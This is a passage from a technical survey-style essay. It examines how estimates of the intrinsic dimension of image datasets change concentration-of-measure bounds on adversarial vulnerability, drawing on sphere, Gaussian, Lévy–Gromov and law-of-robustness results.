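Other methods don't always give that order. Local PCA gives MNIST four times the dimension of CIFAR-10. TwoNN gives CIFAR-10 a dimension of 11 in one paper and 32 in another. Both papers used the same formula and dataset, so the difference must come from the implementation or from how the researchers prepared the images. One possible cause is how they handled the largest distance ratios, which can distort the fit.

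Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight methods on the 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven of the estimates lie between 8 and 15, and the eighth, from a version of local PCA that adjusts for curvature, is 85. One of the seven, DANCo's 10, comes from earlier studies, because the survey's own DANCo runs on real data often gave values close to the number of pixels. The 85 is probably an error, since the same method gave 26 on the face pictures, which are known to have three degrees of freedom. Ordinary local PCA gave 10 on those pictures, and the other six methods gave 3.5 to 5.9. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux think both PCA methods err because real images have many small but nonzero eigenvalues.

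Contrast is a more serious source of doubt. Huang and colleagues used four variants of their distance-and-angle method on ImageNet pictures of koalas and got values from 21 to 45. They then normalised each picture by subtracting its average brightness and dividing by its contrast. One variant's estimate rose from 25 to 72, and another's from 45 to 70. Normalising removes two ways pictures can differ, so it can't add dimensions. Either the original estimates were too low or the new ones are too high. Uneven contrast lowered the estimate in the researchers' simulation, which suggests that the original koala estimates were too low. But normalising also magnifies the noise in low-contrast pictures, and noise pushes estimates up.

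### Tests on generated images

Nobody knows the true dimension of a set of photographs, so Pope and colleagues tested MLE on generated images. They used BigGAN, a neural network that turns 128 random numbers into a 128-by-128-pixel picture of a chosen ImageNet class. They set most of the numbers to zero and varied the rest. The network's operations can't increase dimension, so pictures made from 10 free numbers have an intrinsic dimension of at most 10, in a space of 49,152 dimensions.

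For pictures of basenjis, a dog breed, the estimates settled near 10 as the number of pictures grew. For several other classes, they stayed below 10 at every k. Pope and colleagues suggest that the pictures of coffee, one of these classes, do not use all ten dimensions. The ten free numbers only limit the true dimension to at most 10, so we can't tell how much of a shortfall is due to the estimator's error.

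With 10,000 basenji pictures, the results for other numbers of free entries were:

| Free numbers | MLE, k = 3 | MLE, k = 5 | MLE, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

With up to 16 free numbers, the estimates rise with the limit, though some exceed it by nearly half. This is good evidence that MLE can find a small dimension in a very large pixel space. Beyond 16, the estimates rise more and more slowly, and those for 64 and 128 free numbers are indistinguishable. An estimate of about 30 from this many pictures is therefore compatible with a much higher limit.

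The dimension of generated pictures may also be easier to estimate than that of photographs. A generator is a smooth function of its inputs, which matches the estimator's assumptions, and its pictures contain no camera sensor noise. The test on basenjis confirms that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold, but we don't know whether they hold for photographs.

### Too few images

Neighbour methods rely on close neighbours, and in high dimensions there are none. If n points fill a d-dimensional ball evenly, the distance from the centre to the nearest point is typically about n^(−1/d) of the radius. With 60,000 points, that is 43% of the radius in 13 dimensions and 90% in 100. With 1.2 million points, roughly the size of ImageNet, it is still 87% in 100 dimensions. The growth law for small balls no longer describes neighbourhoods that wide.

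For points spread evenly over a sphere, we can calculate how far this lowers the estimate. If θ is the angle at the sphere's centre between a point and its nearest neighbours, the number of points within reach grows with an exponent of roughly

d · (1 − tan²(θ/2))

instead of d. With 60,000 points on a 100-dimensional sphere, θ is about 67 degrees. A fuller version of the calculation gives these approximate values for MLE with k = 5:

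| True dimension | Estimate from 60,000 points | Estimate from 1.2 million points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 18 |
| 50 | 36 | 39 |
| 100 | 59 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 270 |

For TwoNN with 500 points on a 20-dimensional sphere, the calculation gives 16.2, close to the average of 15.9 that Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found over 100 simulated samples. Using twenty times as many points barely improves the estimate. But the correction is moderate for dimensions in the tens. If ImageNet were spread evenly over a sphere, its MLE value of 38 at k = 5 would imply a true dimension of just under 50.

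Photographs are spread less evenly, which makes the underestimate much worse. Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images along a fixed set of directions, so the true dimension was at least the number of directions. With 256 directions, the MLE estimate at k = 5 rose only from 21 to 28, whereas points spread evenly over a 256-dimensional sphere would have given more than 100. With 2,560 directions, the estimate was 197. Pope and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the small sample, and note that the differences between the images may still outweigh the noise. If so, an image's nearest neighbours are mostly those that resembled it before the noise was added, and the estimate largely reflects the few directions in which the pictures differ most.

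An MLE value in the twenties is therefore compatible with a true dimension in the hundreds if most of those dimensions carry little of the variation. Salvatore and colleagues, however, consider the samples large enough for TwoNN to give reliable values for natural images. The noise experiment used MLE, but TwoNN depends on the same neighbour distances, so the experiment is a reason to treat the TwoNN values for photographs as lower bounds.

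The estimates in the BigGAN test probably plateau because the extra free numbers hardly change the pictures. A shortage of pictures alone doesn't explain the plateau. With 10,000 points spread evenly over spheres of 64 and 128 dimensions, MLE at k = 20 would give about 38 and 60, whereas the basenji pictures gave 32 and 31.

### One surface or several

Giving a dataset a single intrinsic dimension assumes that all its images lie on a surface with the same dimension everywhere. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that the images lie on separate surfaces of different dimensions, roughly one for each class. For example, one can gradually change any handwritten 2 into any other while keeping it a 2 throughout, but changing a 2 into an 8 produces intermediate shapes that are neither.

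Brown and colleagues tested whether the surfaces are separate by comparing one generator for the whole dataset with a set of generators, one for each class, that used the same total computing power. Many image generators apply a continuous function to a connected set of random inputs, so they can only produce a connected set of pictures. If the real classes are separate, a single generator of this kind must also produce some pictures that lie between them. The researchers scored the pictures with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated pictures are more like real ones. Separate generators improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. When the researchers divided the images at random instead of by class, the scores got worse, so the gain did not come from the extra parameters.

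On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, separate generators did worse, and Brown and colleagues suspect that each class had too few images. Where separate generators did better, the reason may be that one class is easier to learn than ten, which would help even if the classes touched. The experiment therefore supports the idea that classes lie on separate surfaces but does not prove it.

The evidence that classes differ in dimension is more direct. Brown and colleagues applied MLE to each class separately and found a wide range of values within every dataset they tested except SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The range changed little with k, and repeated subsampling indicated that it was not due to chance. For CIFAR-10, Haldar and colleagues report MLE values of 18 for aeroplanes, 20 for ships, 21 for cars, 24 for trucks and 28 for the whole dataset. The whole-dataset value could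 be higher because the full dataset has ten times as many images as each class, which reduces the underestimate, or because some of an image's nearest neighbours belong to other classes.

The sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies to one class at a time, so the relevant dimension estimates are those for single classes. The error-region theorem applies to the whole data distribution, and no single d describes that distribution if it consists of separate surfaces.

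### Larger pictures

Increasing the resolution of images does not necessarily increase their intrinsic dimension. Copying each pixel into a two-by-two block quadruples the ambient dimension D but leaves the intrinsic dimension d unchanged. A sharper photograph contains new detail, but much of it depends on what was already visible.

The available measurements are consistent with intrinsic dimension d growing more slowly than the number of pixel values D as resolution increases. For pairs of ImageNet classes reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, Pope and colleagues estimated d at 15 to 22, depending on the neighbour count k. Their estimates for the full dataset at 224 by 224 pixels are about twice as high, although D is 49 times as large. Part of this increase may come from the larger number of images and classes. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a diffusion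 model on small images and found that, for some datasets, shrinking the images reduced D faster than d. The paper calls this limited evidence. For classes from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, Salvatore and colleagues got a TwoNN value of about 45 at 224 by 224 pixels, roughly twice their value for a CIFAR-10 class.

In the sphere theorem's concentration bound, the distance at which a class becomes vulnerable shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, so moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet image size cuts it to a seventh if V_c stays the same. If the bound used d instead of D, and d only doubled, the distance would shrink by less than a third.

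### The distance between images and the size of an attack

A neighbour method measures dimension at the distance between neighbouring images, which is much larger than an adversarial change. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the full range, so two random images are roughly 20 apart in l2 distance. If the number of images within a given distance grows with an exponent between 21 and 26, as the MLE values suggest, the nearest of 50,000 images is still about 12 to 14 away. This estimate is rough, and the true spacing is smaller if the growth is slower at large distances. The usual l∞ attack moves an image by at most 1.74 in l2 distance. The spacing is about seven times that, and would still be more than three times that if the estimate were twice the true value.

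Collecting more photographs won't close the gap. In 20 dimensions, bringing neighbours seven times closer takes 7^20, or nearly 10^17, times as many images.

The dimension could be very different at the smaller scale. Suppose that camera noise changes each of the 3,072 values independently by about one brightness step. Two photographs of the same scene would then be about 0.3 apart. This noise would have almost no effect on the distance between neighbours 12 apart, so it wouldn't show in the MLE or TwoNN values. But at distances well below 0.3, the same dataset would have all 3,072 dimensions. The dimension at the size of an attack therefore depends on how much fine variation of this kind the images contain.

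Diffusion models can examine smaller scales because the researcher chooses the noise level, which may be why their estimates for MNIST are so much larger. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* found a dimension for MNIST similar to the one Stanczuk and colleagues found, and Huang and colleagues cite an average near 130 from the paper that introduced FLIPD. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* concludes from such results that MLE severely underestimates the dimension.

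A shortage of images can't explain the whole difference between the diffusion estimate of 66 and the survey's MLE value of 9. If the 6,742 images of the digit 1 were spread evenly over a 66-dimensional sphere, MLE would still give about 40. Either the images vary very little along most of the 66 dimensions, for example through slight changes in the grey pixels at the edge of a stroke, or the diffusion estimate is too high.

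The diffusion estimate may also be unreliable. In Osada's tests on artificial data, the score-vector method could count almost every pixel value as a dimension. Stanczuk and colleagues recommend taking the largest value over several images, while MLE averages over all of them. They have evidence that the largest value is the most accurate on artificial surfaces, but when the images differ in complexity, it describes the most complex ones. The network also learns from the same widely spaced images that the other methods use. How it fills the space between them depends partly on its design, and no one has independent data at that scale to check the result.

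Still, the variation between neighbouring images is concentrated in far fewer directions than there are pixel values. Even 152 is less than a fifth of MNIST's 784 dimensions, and the highest value for CIFAR-10, GeoMLE's 96, is about 3% of 3,072. Huang and colleagues' 72 for normalised koalas is about 0.05% of ImageNet's 150,528. If neighbouring photographs differed about equally in thousands of directions, MLE would give hundreds even with these sample sizes, but it gives at most 43. The exact number is uncertain by a factor of at least two or three for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and by about ten for MNIST, so a conclusion about robustness that holds at d = 20 but fails at d = 100 is not yet safe.

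## What happens if intrinsic dimension simply replaces the pixel count?

A sphere in D-dimensional space has a surface of D − 1 dimensions, and D − 1 is the number in the exponent of the sphere theorem. The simplest way to allow for low intrinsic dimension is to put d there instead. This treats the images as points on a d-dimensional sphere of radius 1 somewhere in pixel space. Suppose that a class covers this sphere evenly, so that V_c = 1. The probability that the classifier gets a random point of the class wrong, or that the point has an adversarial example within ε, is then at least

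1 − √(π/8) · exp(−dε²/2)

Setting this to 99% gives ε = 2.88/√d, in radians along the sphere. With the highest maximum-likelihood estimates of Pope and colleagues as d, the results are:

| Dataset | D | d | ε using the pixel count | ε using d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 13 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 26 | 0.052 | 0.56 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 43 | 0.007 | 0.44 | 59 |

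Replacing the pixel count D with the intrinsic dimension d increases the distance an attacker needs by a factor of about √(D/d). The distance also varies much less from one dataset to another. An attacker on ImageNet needs more than half the distance needed on MNIST when calculated with d, compared with only a fourteenth when calculated with D.

Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about 1.57 radians apart, so 0.56 radians is more than a third of the way to an unrelated picture. Random CIFAR-10 images are about 20 apart in l2 pixel distance, which corresponds roughly to a sphere of radius 14. On that sphere, the 0.56 radians computed from d is an l2 distance of about 7.9, and the 0.052 radians computed from the pixel count is about 0.7. The usual l∞ attack moves an image 1.74 in l2 distance, which is more than twice the 0.7 but less than a quarter of the 7.9.

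This conclusion holds despite the uncertainty about d. At d = 100, the required distance is still about 4. For 1.74 to be enough, d would have to be about 550, far above any of the estimates for CIFAR-10.

For small perturbations, the formula can give a value below the minimum error we already know. At d = 26 and ε = 0.1, it gives 0.45. But if a class covers the whole sphere evenly and the classifier assigns its label to at most half the sphere, the classifier mislabels at least half the class even without any perturbation. The formula exceeds 0.5 only when ε is above 0.13 radians, slightly more than the 0.12 that the usual attack can reach.

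The bound is weak partly because the formula is an approximation. By exact calculation, expanding a half sphere in 26 dimensions by 0.1 radians covers 69% of the sphere, and expanding it by 0.45 radians covers 99%. But V_c = 1 is the assumption most favourable to the attacker. With V_c = 10, as when ten equal classes divide the sphere, the bound is vacuous up to 0.38 radians, about three times the maximum distance of the usual attack.

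### Surfaces on which probability does not concentrate

The substitution assumes that the data behave like points on a round sphere, which the value of d does not guarantee. Suppose half the data lie on one 1,000-dimensional sphere and half on another, with a gap of 10 between them. Each sphere holds half the probability, and expanding it by ε adds no more until ε reaches 10. A classifier that gives each sphere its own label is perfectly robust to smaller changes, however many dimensions the spheres have.

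The surface can also fail to concentrate even if it is connected. For example, a tube 10 units long whose cross-section is a tiny 25-dimensional sphere is a connected, 26-dimensional surface. If we cut the tube across the middle and expand one half by 0.56, the expanded half covers 55.6% of the tube. The same expansion of half a 26-dimensional unit sphere would cover at least 99% of the sphere. Two large lumps joined by a narrow neck cause the same problem, because very little probability lies close to a cut through the neck.

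Estimates of intrinsic dimension depend on small neighbourhoods, which look the same on these shapes as on a sphere, so the estimates can't distinguish them. Concentration, however, depends on the shape of the whole surface.

Image classes may resemble the two distant spheres, since Brown and colleagues found evidence that they lie on separate surfaces. The sphere theorem would then not apply to a good classifier, because it requires a class's label to cover at most half of the surface, and a good classifier gives that label to nearly all of the class's surface. The error-region theorem can still apply to each surface separately. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of a class, the bound depends on how fast that 1% expands within the class's surface.

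### Curvature and density

Positive Ricci curvature is one condition that guarantees fast expansion. On a sphere, paths that start side by side in the same direction draw together, as lines of longitude do on the way to the pole, while on a flat sheet they stay parallel. The Ricci curvature in a direction adds up this tendency over the d − 1 perpendicular directions. It is (d − 1)/r² everywhere on a sphere of radius r and zero on a flat sheet.

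The Lévy–Gromov theorem extends Lévy's result from spheres to every compact, connected surface whose Ricci curvature is at least that of some sphere of the same dimension. *Gromov's Problem* (Tanaka, 2016) states that any set on such a surface expands at least as much as a cap that covers the same share of the sphere. For a set that covers half the surface, the bound has the same constant √(π/8) as the sphere theorem, but its exponent contains d − 1 instead of d, which raises the CIFAR-10 distance from 0.56 to 0.58. *Sharp and rigid isoperimetric inequalities in metric-measure spaces* (2015) extends the theorem to many spaces that are not smooth.

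The theorem covers sets of any size, so it also applies to small error regions. At d = 26, if the error region is a cap containing 1% of the class, an attacker needs to move images up to 0.45 radians to bring half the class into it and 0.90 radians to bring in 99%. With CIFAR-10's pixel count as the dimension, these distances are 0.042 and 0.084 radians. Under the curvature condition, every other 1% region expands at least as much as the cap.

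The condition limits the size of the surface. *Isoperimetric problems and lower bounds on curvature* (2025) shows that the surface's total volume can't exceed that of the sphere. By a theorem of Sumner Myers, no two points on the surface are farther apart than opposite poles of the sphere, which rules out the long tube.

The surface formed by a class of photographs probably doesn't have positive Ricci curvature in every direction. Dimming a picture multiplies all its pixel values by the same factor, which moves it along a straight line towards black. If the dimmed pictures still belong to the class, the class's surface contains part of that line. A surface in pixel space can't have positive Ricci curvature in the direction of a straight line that it contains.

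Uneven density can make up for missing curvature. A normal distribution on a flat sheet concentrates because most of its probability lies near the centre. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, covers both cases with a single condition, known as a transport inequality. Let μ be the distribution of one class. The condition is that, for every other distribution ν on the same surface,

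W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(ν‖μ))

W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. KL is the relative entropy, which measures how much the two distributions differ without regard to distance. When σ is small, a distribution can be far from μ in W₂ only if its KL from μ is large.

The link to adversarial examples takes only a few steps. Let B be the set of points in the class that the classifier gets wrong, with probability err, and let C be the set of points farther than ε from B. Restricting μ to B gives a distribution whose relative entropy is log(1/err), and restricting it to C gives one whose relative entropy is log(1/μ(C)). Turning the first into the second means moving all the probability by more than ε. A route that passes through μ can't be shorter, so

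ε ≤ σ√(2 log(1/err)) + σ√(2 log(1/μ(C)))

The points in C are the ones that are safe from attack. Write ε₀ for the first term on the right. For any ε larger than ε₀, the safe share μ(C) is at most

exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/2σ²)

On a unit sphere, σ is 1/√(d − 1), or 0.2 at d = 26. With a 1% error rate, ε₀ is 0.61, and the bound places at least 99% of the class within 1.21 radians of a misclassified point. The exact figure for caps was 0.90, so the more general method loses some precision, but it covers many more distributions, including normal distributions on flat sheets and the outputs of smooth image generators. Dohmatob also mistakenly lists tori as positively curved. No torus has positive Ricci curvature everywhere, and a long thin one fails to concentrate for the same reason as the tube.

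Dohmatob's result also covers uneven densities, but the bound is weaker. If the highest density on the 26-dimensional sphere is ten times the lowest, σ can be up to ten times as large. With σ at that maximum, ε₀ is about 6 for a 1% error rate, but no two points on the sphere are more than 3.14 apart. The class may still concentrate, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

To test this on real data, Dohmatob attacked an MNIST network that was 98% accurate. As the allowed change to the images grew, the network's accuracy fell slowly at first and then collapsed. Dohmatob considers this a sign that MNIST may have the concentration the theorem requires. The evidence is weak, because poor training could produce the same curve.

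The gap between the assumptions and real images is common in this literature. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most formal derivations use simple synthetic distributions, such as uniform distributions and mixtures of Gaussians. For photographs, we have estimates of d but no comparable evidence that the curvature or density conditions hold.

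### Errors beside the surface

Even if the conditions hold, the substituted bound covers only errors on the data surface. All the probability lies there, so a region just beside the surface has probability zero, however large it is in pixel space. A network could mislabel every point beside the surface and still have an error rate of zero by the theorem's definition. If a CIFAR-10 class has 26 dimensions, 3,046 of the 3,072 independent directions at each image lead off the surface. A weak bound at d = 26 is therefore not evidence that a network is robust.

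Haldar and colleagues describe attacks that stay on the surface as natural and visible to people, and attacks that move off it as unnatural and invisible. A move of 0.56 radians along the surface leads to another plausible picture, and a person would probably notice the difference. If the classifier gets the new picture wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake on an image that could have been in the dataset. The faint, noise-like changes that made adversarial examples famous mostly move off the surface.

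*Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) proposes avoiding the inevitability theorems by estimating the intrinsic dimension of the inputs and reducing it if necessary. In the formula with intrinsic dimension d in place of the pixel count, cutting d to a quarter doubles the distance an attacker must move an input along the data surface. This increase is not guaranteed for changes that move the input off the surface.

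### A bound on neighbour rankings

One theorem used intrinsic dimension from the start. *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) studied how far an attacker must move a point to change which data point is its nearest neighbour. Some classifiers copy the nearest neighbour's label, so the classification changes if the new neighbour has a different label. *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to search systems, which return the items most similar to a query, and to attacks that push a point down the ranking.

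By the growth law behind the dimension estimators, the distance from a query to its k-th neighbour grows like k^(1/d). The 1,000th neighbour is therefore 1,000^(1/d) times as far away as the nearest. This factor is 1.30 at d = 26 and 1.002 at d = 3,072. To bring the 1,000th neighbour level with the first, an attacker can push it straight towards the query, by 23% of its distance at d = 26 and by 0.2% at d = 3,072. In general, moving a point from rank k to rank j takes a fraction of about

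1 − (j/k)^(1/d)

of its distance. For large d, this is close to log(k/j)/d, so replacing D with d raises the required change by roughly D/d. In the sphere theorem, the increase was only the square root of that.

In a rough conversion to pixel values for CIFAR-10, if an image's nearest neighbour is about 12 away in l2 distance, its 1,000th neighbour is nearly 16 away. Bringing the 1,000th neighbour as close as the nearest takes a change of about 3.7, twice the size of the usual attack.

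Furon (2022), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval*, derived the full probability distribution of the required change in the limit of a very large dataset. The ball that reaches the j-th neighbour fills a share of the larger ball, around the same point, that reaches the k-th neighbour. This share of the volume follows a Beta(j, k − j) distribution. If b is a random draw from that distribution, the required fraction is 1 − b^(1/d).

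The result contradicts a theorem in the 2020 paper that any push slightly larger than the fraction above is certain to succeed. Furon shows that success depends on chance, because the nearest neighbour may be unusually close. At d = 26, the 23% push from 1,000th to first place works only 37% of the time. It takes a 36% push to succeed 99% of the time.

Furon compared the predicted distribution with neighbour distances in six large datasets. Two of them contained feature vectors, lists of 2,048 numbers that a neural network had computed from CIFAR and ImageNet images. Their local dimension was often above 30. The predictions fitted closely, with a small shift for these two datasets, which were too small to reach the limit. The prediction failed for some searches in web data, and Furon suspects that those datasets mix true matches, or near-copies, with unrelated items. Furon estimated the dimension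 from the same neighbour distances, so the close fit mainly confirms the growth law.

The theorem uses only distances from the query, so it does not require the moved point to stay on the data surface, and in that respect it is more general than the substituted sphere bound. But it is about rankings, and an ordinary neural network does not choose a label by finding the nearest training image. The required change is also a fraction of the distance between neighbours, which shrinks as the dataset grows. Furon also points out that, in feature space, there may be no image that produces the feature vector the attacker wants.

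### Dimension and the size of a robust network

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, use concentration to calculate how large a robust model must be. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a model's output per unit change in its input. Suppose that a model with p adjustable parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

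√(nd/p)

A smooth fit needs about nd parameters, d times as many as an arbitrary fit. In a concentrated space, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most inputs, so the chance that it matches n random labels is only about exp(−nd/L²). A smooth fit therefore requires a very large family of functions, and hence many parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke argue that d can be the intrinsic dimension. The law provably holds with it if the data surface has Ricci curvature of order d throughout, and it also allows mixtures of several such surfaces. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the concentration assumption in one version of the theorem. Bubeck and Sellke then apply the law to real datasets, in a discussion that they call highly speculative. The predicted number of parameters depends strongly on the dimension:

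| Dataset | nd using the estimates above (13 and 43) | Bubeck and Sellke's prediction | nd using the pixel count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 800,000 | 1 million to 10 million | 47 million |
| ImageNet | 600 million | 10 billion to 100 billion | 2 trillion |

For MNIST, their range corresponds to an effective dimension of 15 to 150. They compare it with earlier experiments in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Effective dimensions near the estimates fit these results much better than the pixel count does. However, the experiments measured robustness to l∞ changes on test images, while the law concerns l2 changes and the fit to training data.

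For ImageNet, the choice of dimension reverses the conclusion about whether networks are large enough. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 but assume that the effective dimension is only a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count, and so suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because networks are too small. At the time, the networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion parameters. With d = 43, the law requires about 600 million, so some of these networks were already large enough. This figure assumes 14 million images. For the usual thousand-class version, which has 1.2 million, every ImageNet figure in the table falls by a factor of about 12.

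Bubeck and Sellke give a reason why the effective dimension could exceed the estimates. On a sphere of radius r, the same change in pixel values covers a larger angle when r is small, so probability concentrates as if the dimension were d/r². A 43-dimensional sphere with a radius of one quarter would act like one with about 700 dimensions, and they base the lower end of their ImageNet prediction on that value.

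## Is it the number of dimensions that matters, or how the data spread across them?

In Bubeck and Sellke's argument, shrinking a sphere has the same effect as raising its dimension, because the effect depends on the size of a change relative to the spread of the data. For Gaussian (normal) data, we can calculate this effect exactly, and the result depends on the spread in a single direction, not on the number of dimensions.

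### The Gaussian bound

A standard Gaussian distribution has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s, states that if an error region has probability α, its ε-expansion has probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. A half space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, expands by exactly this amount. If it holds 1% of the probability, its boundary is 2.33 from the centre, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. An attacker who can move inputs by 2.33 can push half of all inputs into the half space. Only the coordinate at right angles to the boundary matters, so the distance is the same in 2 dimensions as in 3,072.

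Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended the inequality to Gaussian distributions with different spreads in different directions. For l2 changes, the expansion has probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/s)

where s is the standard deviation along the most variable direction. To prove this, divide each principal direction by its own standard deviation, which turns the data into a standard Gaussian. Undoing this rescaling stretches no direction by more than a factor of s, so a step of ε/s in the rescaled space is at most ε long in the original one. The original expansion therefore contains every point within ε/s of the error region in the rescaled space, and the standard inequality applies there.

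The region that expands least is a half space whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction in which the data vary most. If the data have standard deviation t in the direction perpendicular to a boundary, moving the boundary by ε covers ε/t standard deviations. This ratio is smallest when t equals s, the largest standard deviation in any direction.

Photographs vary most along a direction that is roughly overall brightness. Salvatore and colleagues note that the power in natural images falls with the square of spatial frequency, so gradual changes across the whole picture carry much more variance than fine detail. A classifier that errs only on the darkest 1% of pictures has roughly the kind of error region that expands least when nearby images are added to it. An attacker must darken an ordinary picture considerably to make this classifier err.

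### Stable rank

Dimension returns when we ask whether ε is small compared with the size of the data cloud. Let λ_1, …, λ_D be the variances along the principal directions, largest first. The typical (root-mean-square) distance of a point from the mean is R = √(λ_1 + … + λ_D), and s is √λ_1. The stable rank is

r = (λ_1 + … + λ_D) / λ_1

so R = s√r. Raising a 1% error to 50% takes a change of 2.33s, which is 2.33/√r of the typical distance. If the variance is the same in all D directions, r equals D, and we get the 1/√D of the sphere theorem. The sphere is the special case in which every direction counts equally.

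With unequal variances, the stable rank can be far below the number of dimensions. For example, a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions might have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of the others. Its intrinsic dimension is then 3,072 and its participation ratio is about 770, but its stable rank is only 32. An attacker must move points by 41% of the typical distance to raise a 1% error rate to 50%, compared with 4% if all directions had the same variance.

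The stable rank is never larger than the participation ratio. Since no λ_i exceeds λ_1, the sum of the squared variances is at most λ_1 times the sum of the variances. Putting this into the denominator of the participation ratio gives

PR ≥ (λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1 · (λ_1 + … + λ_D)) = r

The sum of squares is also at least λ_1², so the stable rank is at least √PR. Salvatore and colleagues found a participation ratio of about 10 for a CIFAR-10 class, so its stable rank is between about 3 and 10. If the class were Gaussian, raising a 1% error to 50% would take a perturbation of between 74% and 131% of the typical distance. For ImageNet classes, with a participation ratio of about 20, it would take at least 52%.

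The table below converts these fractions to pixel distances, again using about 14 as the distance of a typical CIFAR-10 image from the mean. That figure is for the whole dataset, so it is only approximate for a single class.

| Spread of the data | Change that raises 1% error to 50%, as a share of typical distance | The same change in l2 distance | Least error after an l2 change of 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
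| 3,072 equal directions | 4% | 0.6 | over 99.99% |
| 26 equal directions | 46% | 6.4 | 4.5% |
| Stable rank of 10 | 74% | 10.3 | 2.7% |

If the data spread equally across 3,072 directions, an l2 attack of size 1.74, the largest l2 norm the usual l∞ attack can reach, would defeat every classifier with a 1% error rate. If the stable rank is 10, the bound guarantees only that the same attack raises the error from 1% to at least 2.7%.

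The l∞ attack is weaker because it can't put the whole 1.74 into a few pixels. Prescott and colleagues show that for l∞ changes and a standard Gaussian, the region that expands least depends on one coordinate. As a rough illustration, suppose one pixel value is Gaussian with a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range, and a classifier errs only when this value is in its top 5%. A change of 8/255 then raises the error from 5% to 6.4%, compared with 10.5% from the l2 formula for a stable rank of 10.

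The bound also avoids much of the uncertainty about intrinsic dimension. We need only the largest variance to use it, whether d is 20 or 100, and that variance is much easier to estimate from a few thousand images than the distances between close neighbours. Camera noise of one brightness step in every pixel value would give a dataset all 3,072 dimensions at small scales, but it would add less than a thousandth to the total variance and hardly change s.

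### Images from a smooth generator

Photographs are not Gaussian, but many image generators start from Gaussian noise. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used this to extend the bound to more realistic images. Their generator is a neural network that turns d latent variables, each an independent standard normal number, into an image. Let L be its Lipschitz constant, so that moving the latent variables by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. If no label covers more than half of the generated images, then for any classifier the share of images whose label changes within a distance ε is at least

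1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ε²/2L²)

The proof follows that of the sphere theorem but replaces Lévy's inequality with the Gaussian inequality for latent vectors. This works because a step of ε/L in latent space moves the image by at most ε. The result also applies to perfect classifiers and human judgement. The altered image is still an output of the generator, so the perturbation is on-manifold.

The number of latent variables matters only relative to the norm of the images. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average norm equals that of the latent vectors, about √d. A change of 2L, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant, is then enough to alter the label of more than 80% of images. If L is 1, this change is 20% of the norm for 100 latent variables and 2% for 10,000. If L is 10, the change for 100 latent variables is twice the norm, so the bound doesn't rule out robustness to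 small perturbations. They conclude that if people are robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many latent variables.

They tested the bound with DCGAN, an early image generator, using 100 latent variables. The table gives the distance within which the label changes for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the average image norm.

| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
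|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for any classifier | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Trained networks, on-manifold changes | 0.031–0.033 | 0.005–0.008 |
| Trained networks, any change | 0.004–0.014 | 0.0002–0.002 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network, trained on adversarial examples, was 50 times less robust to arbitrary changes than the limit. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that a classifier need not be much weaker against off-manifold changes. If each input is replaced with the nearest image the generator can produce before it is labeled, the resulting classifier is at least half as robust to arbitrary changes as the original is to on-manifold ones. The networks in the table were between 2 and 30 times less robust to arbitrary changes than to on-manifold ones.

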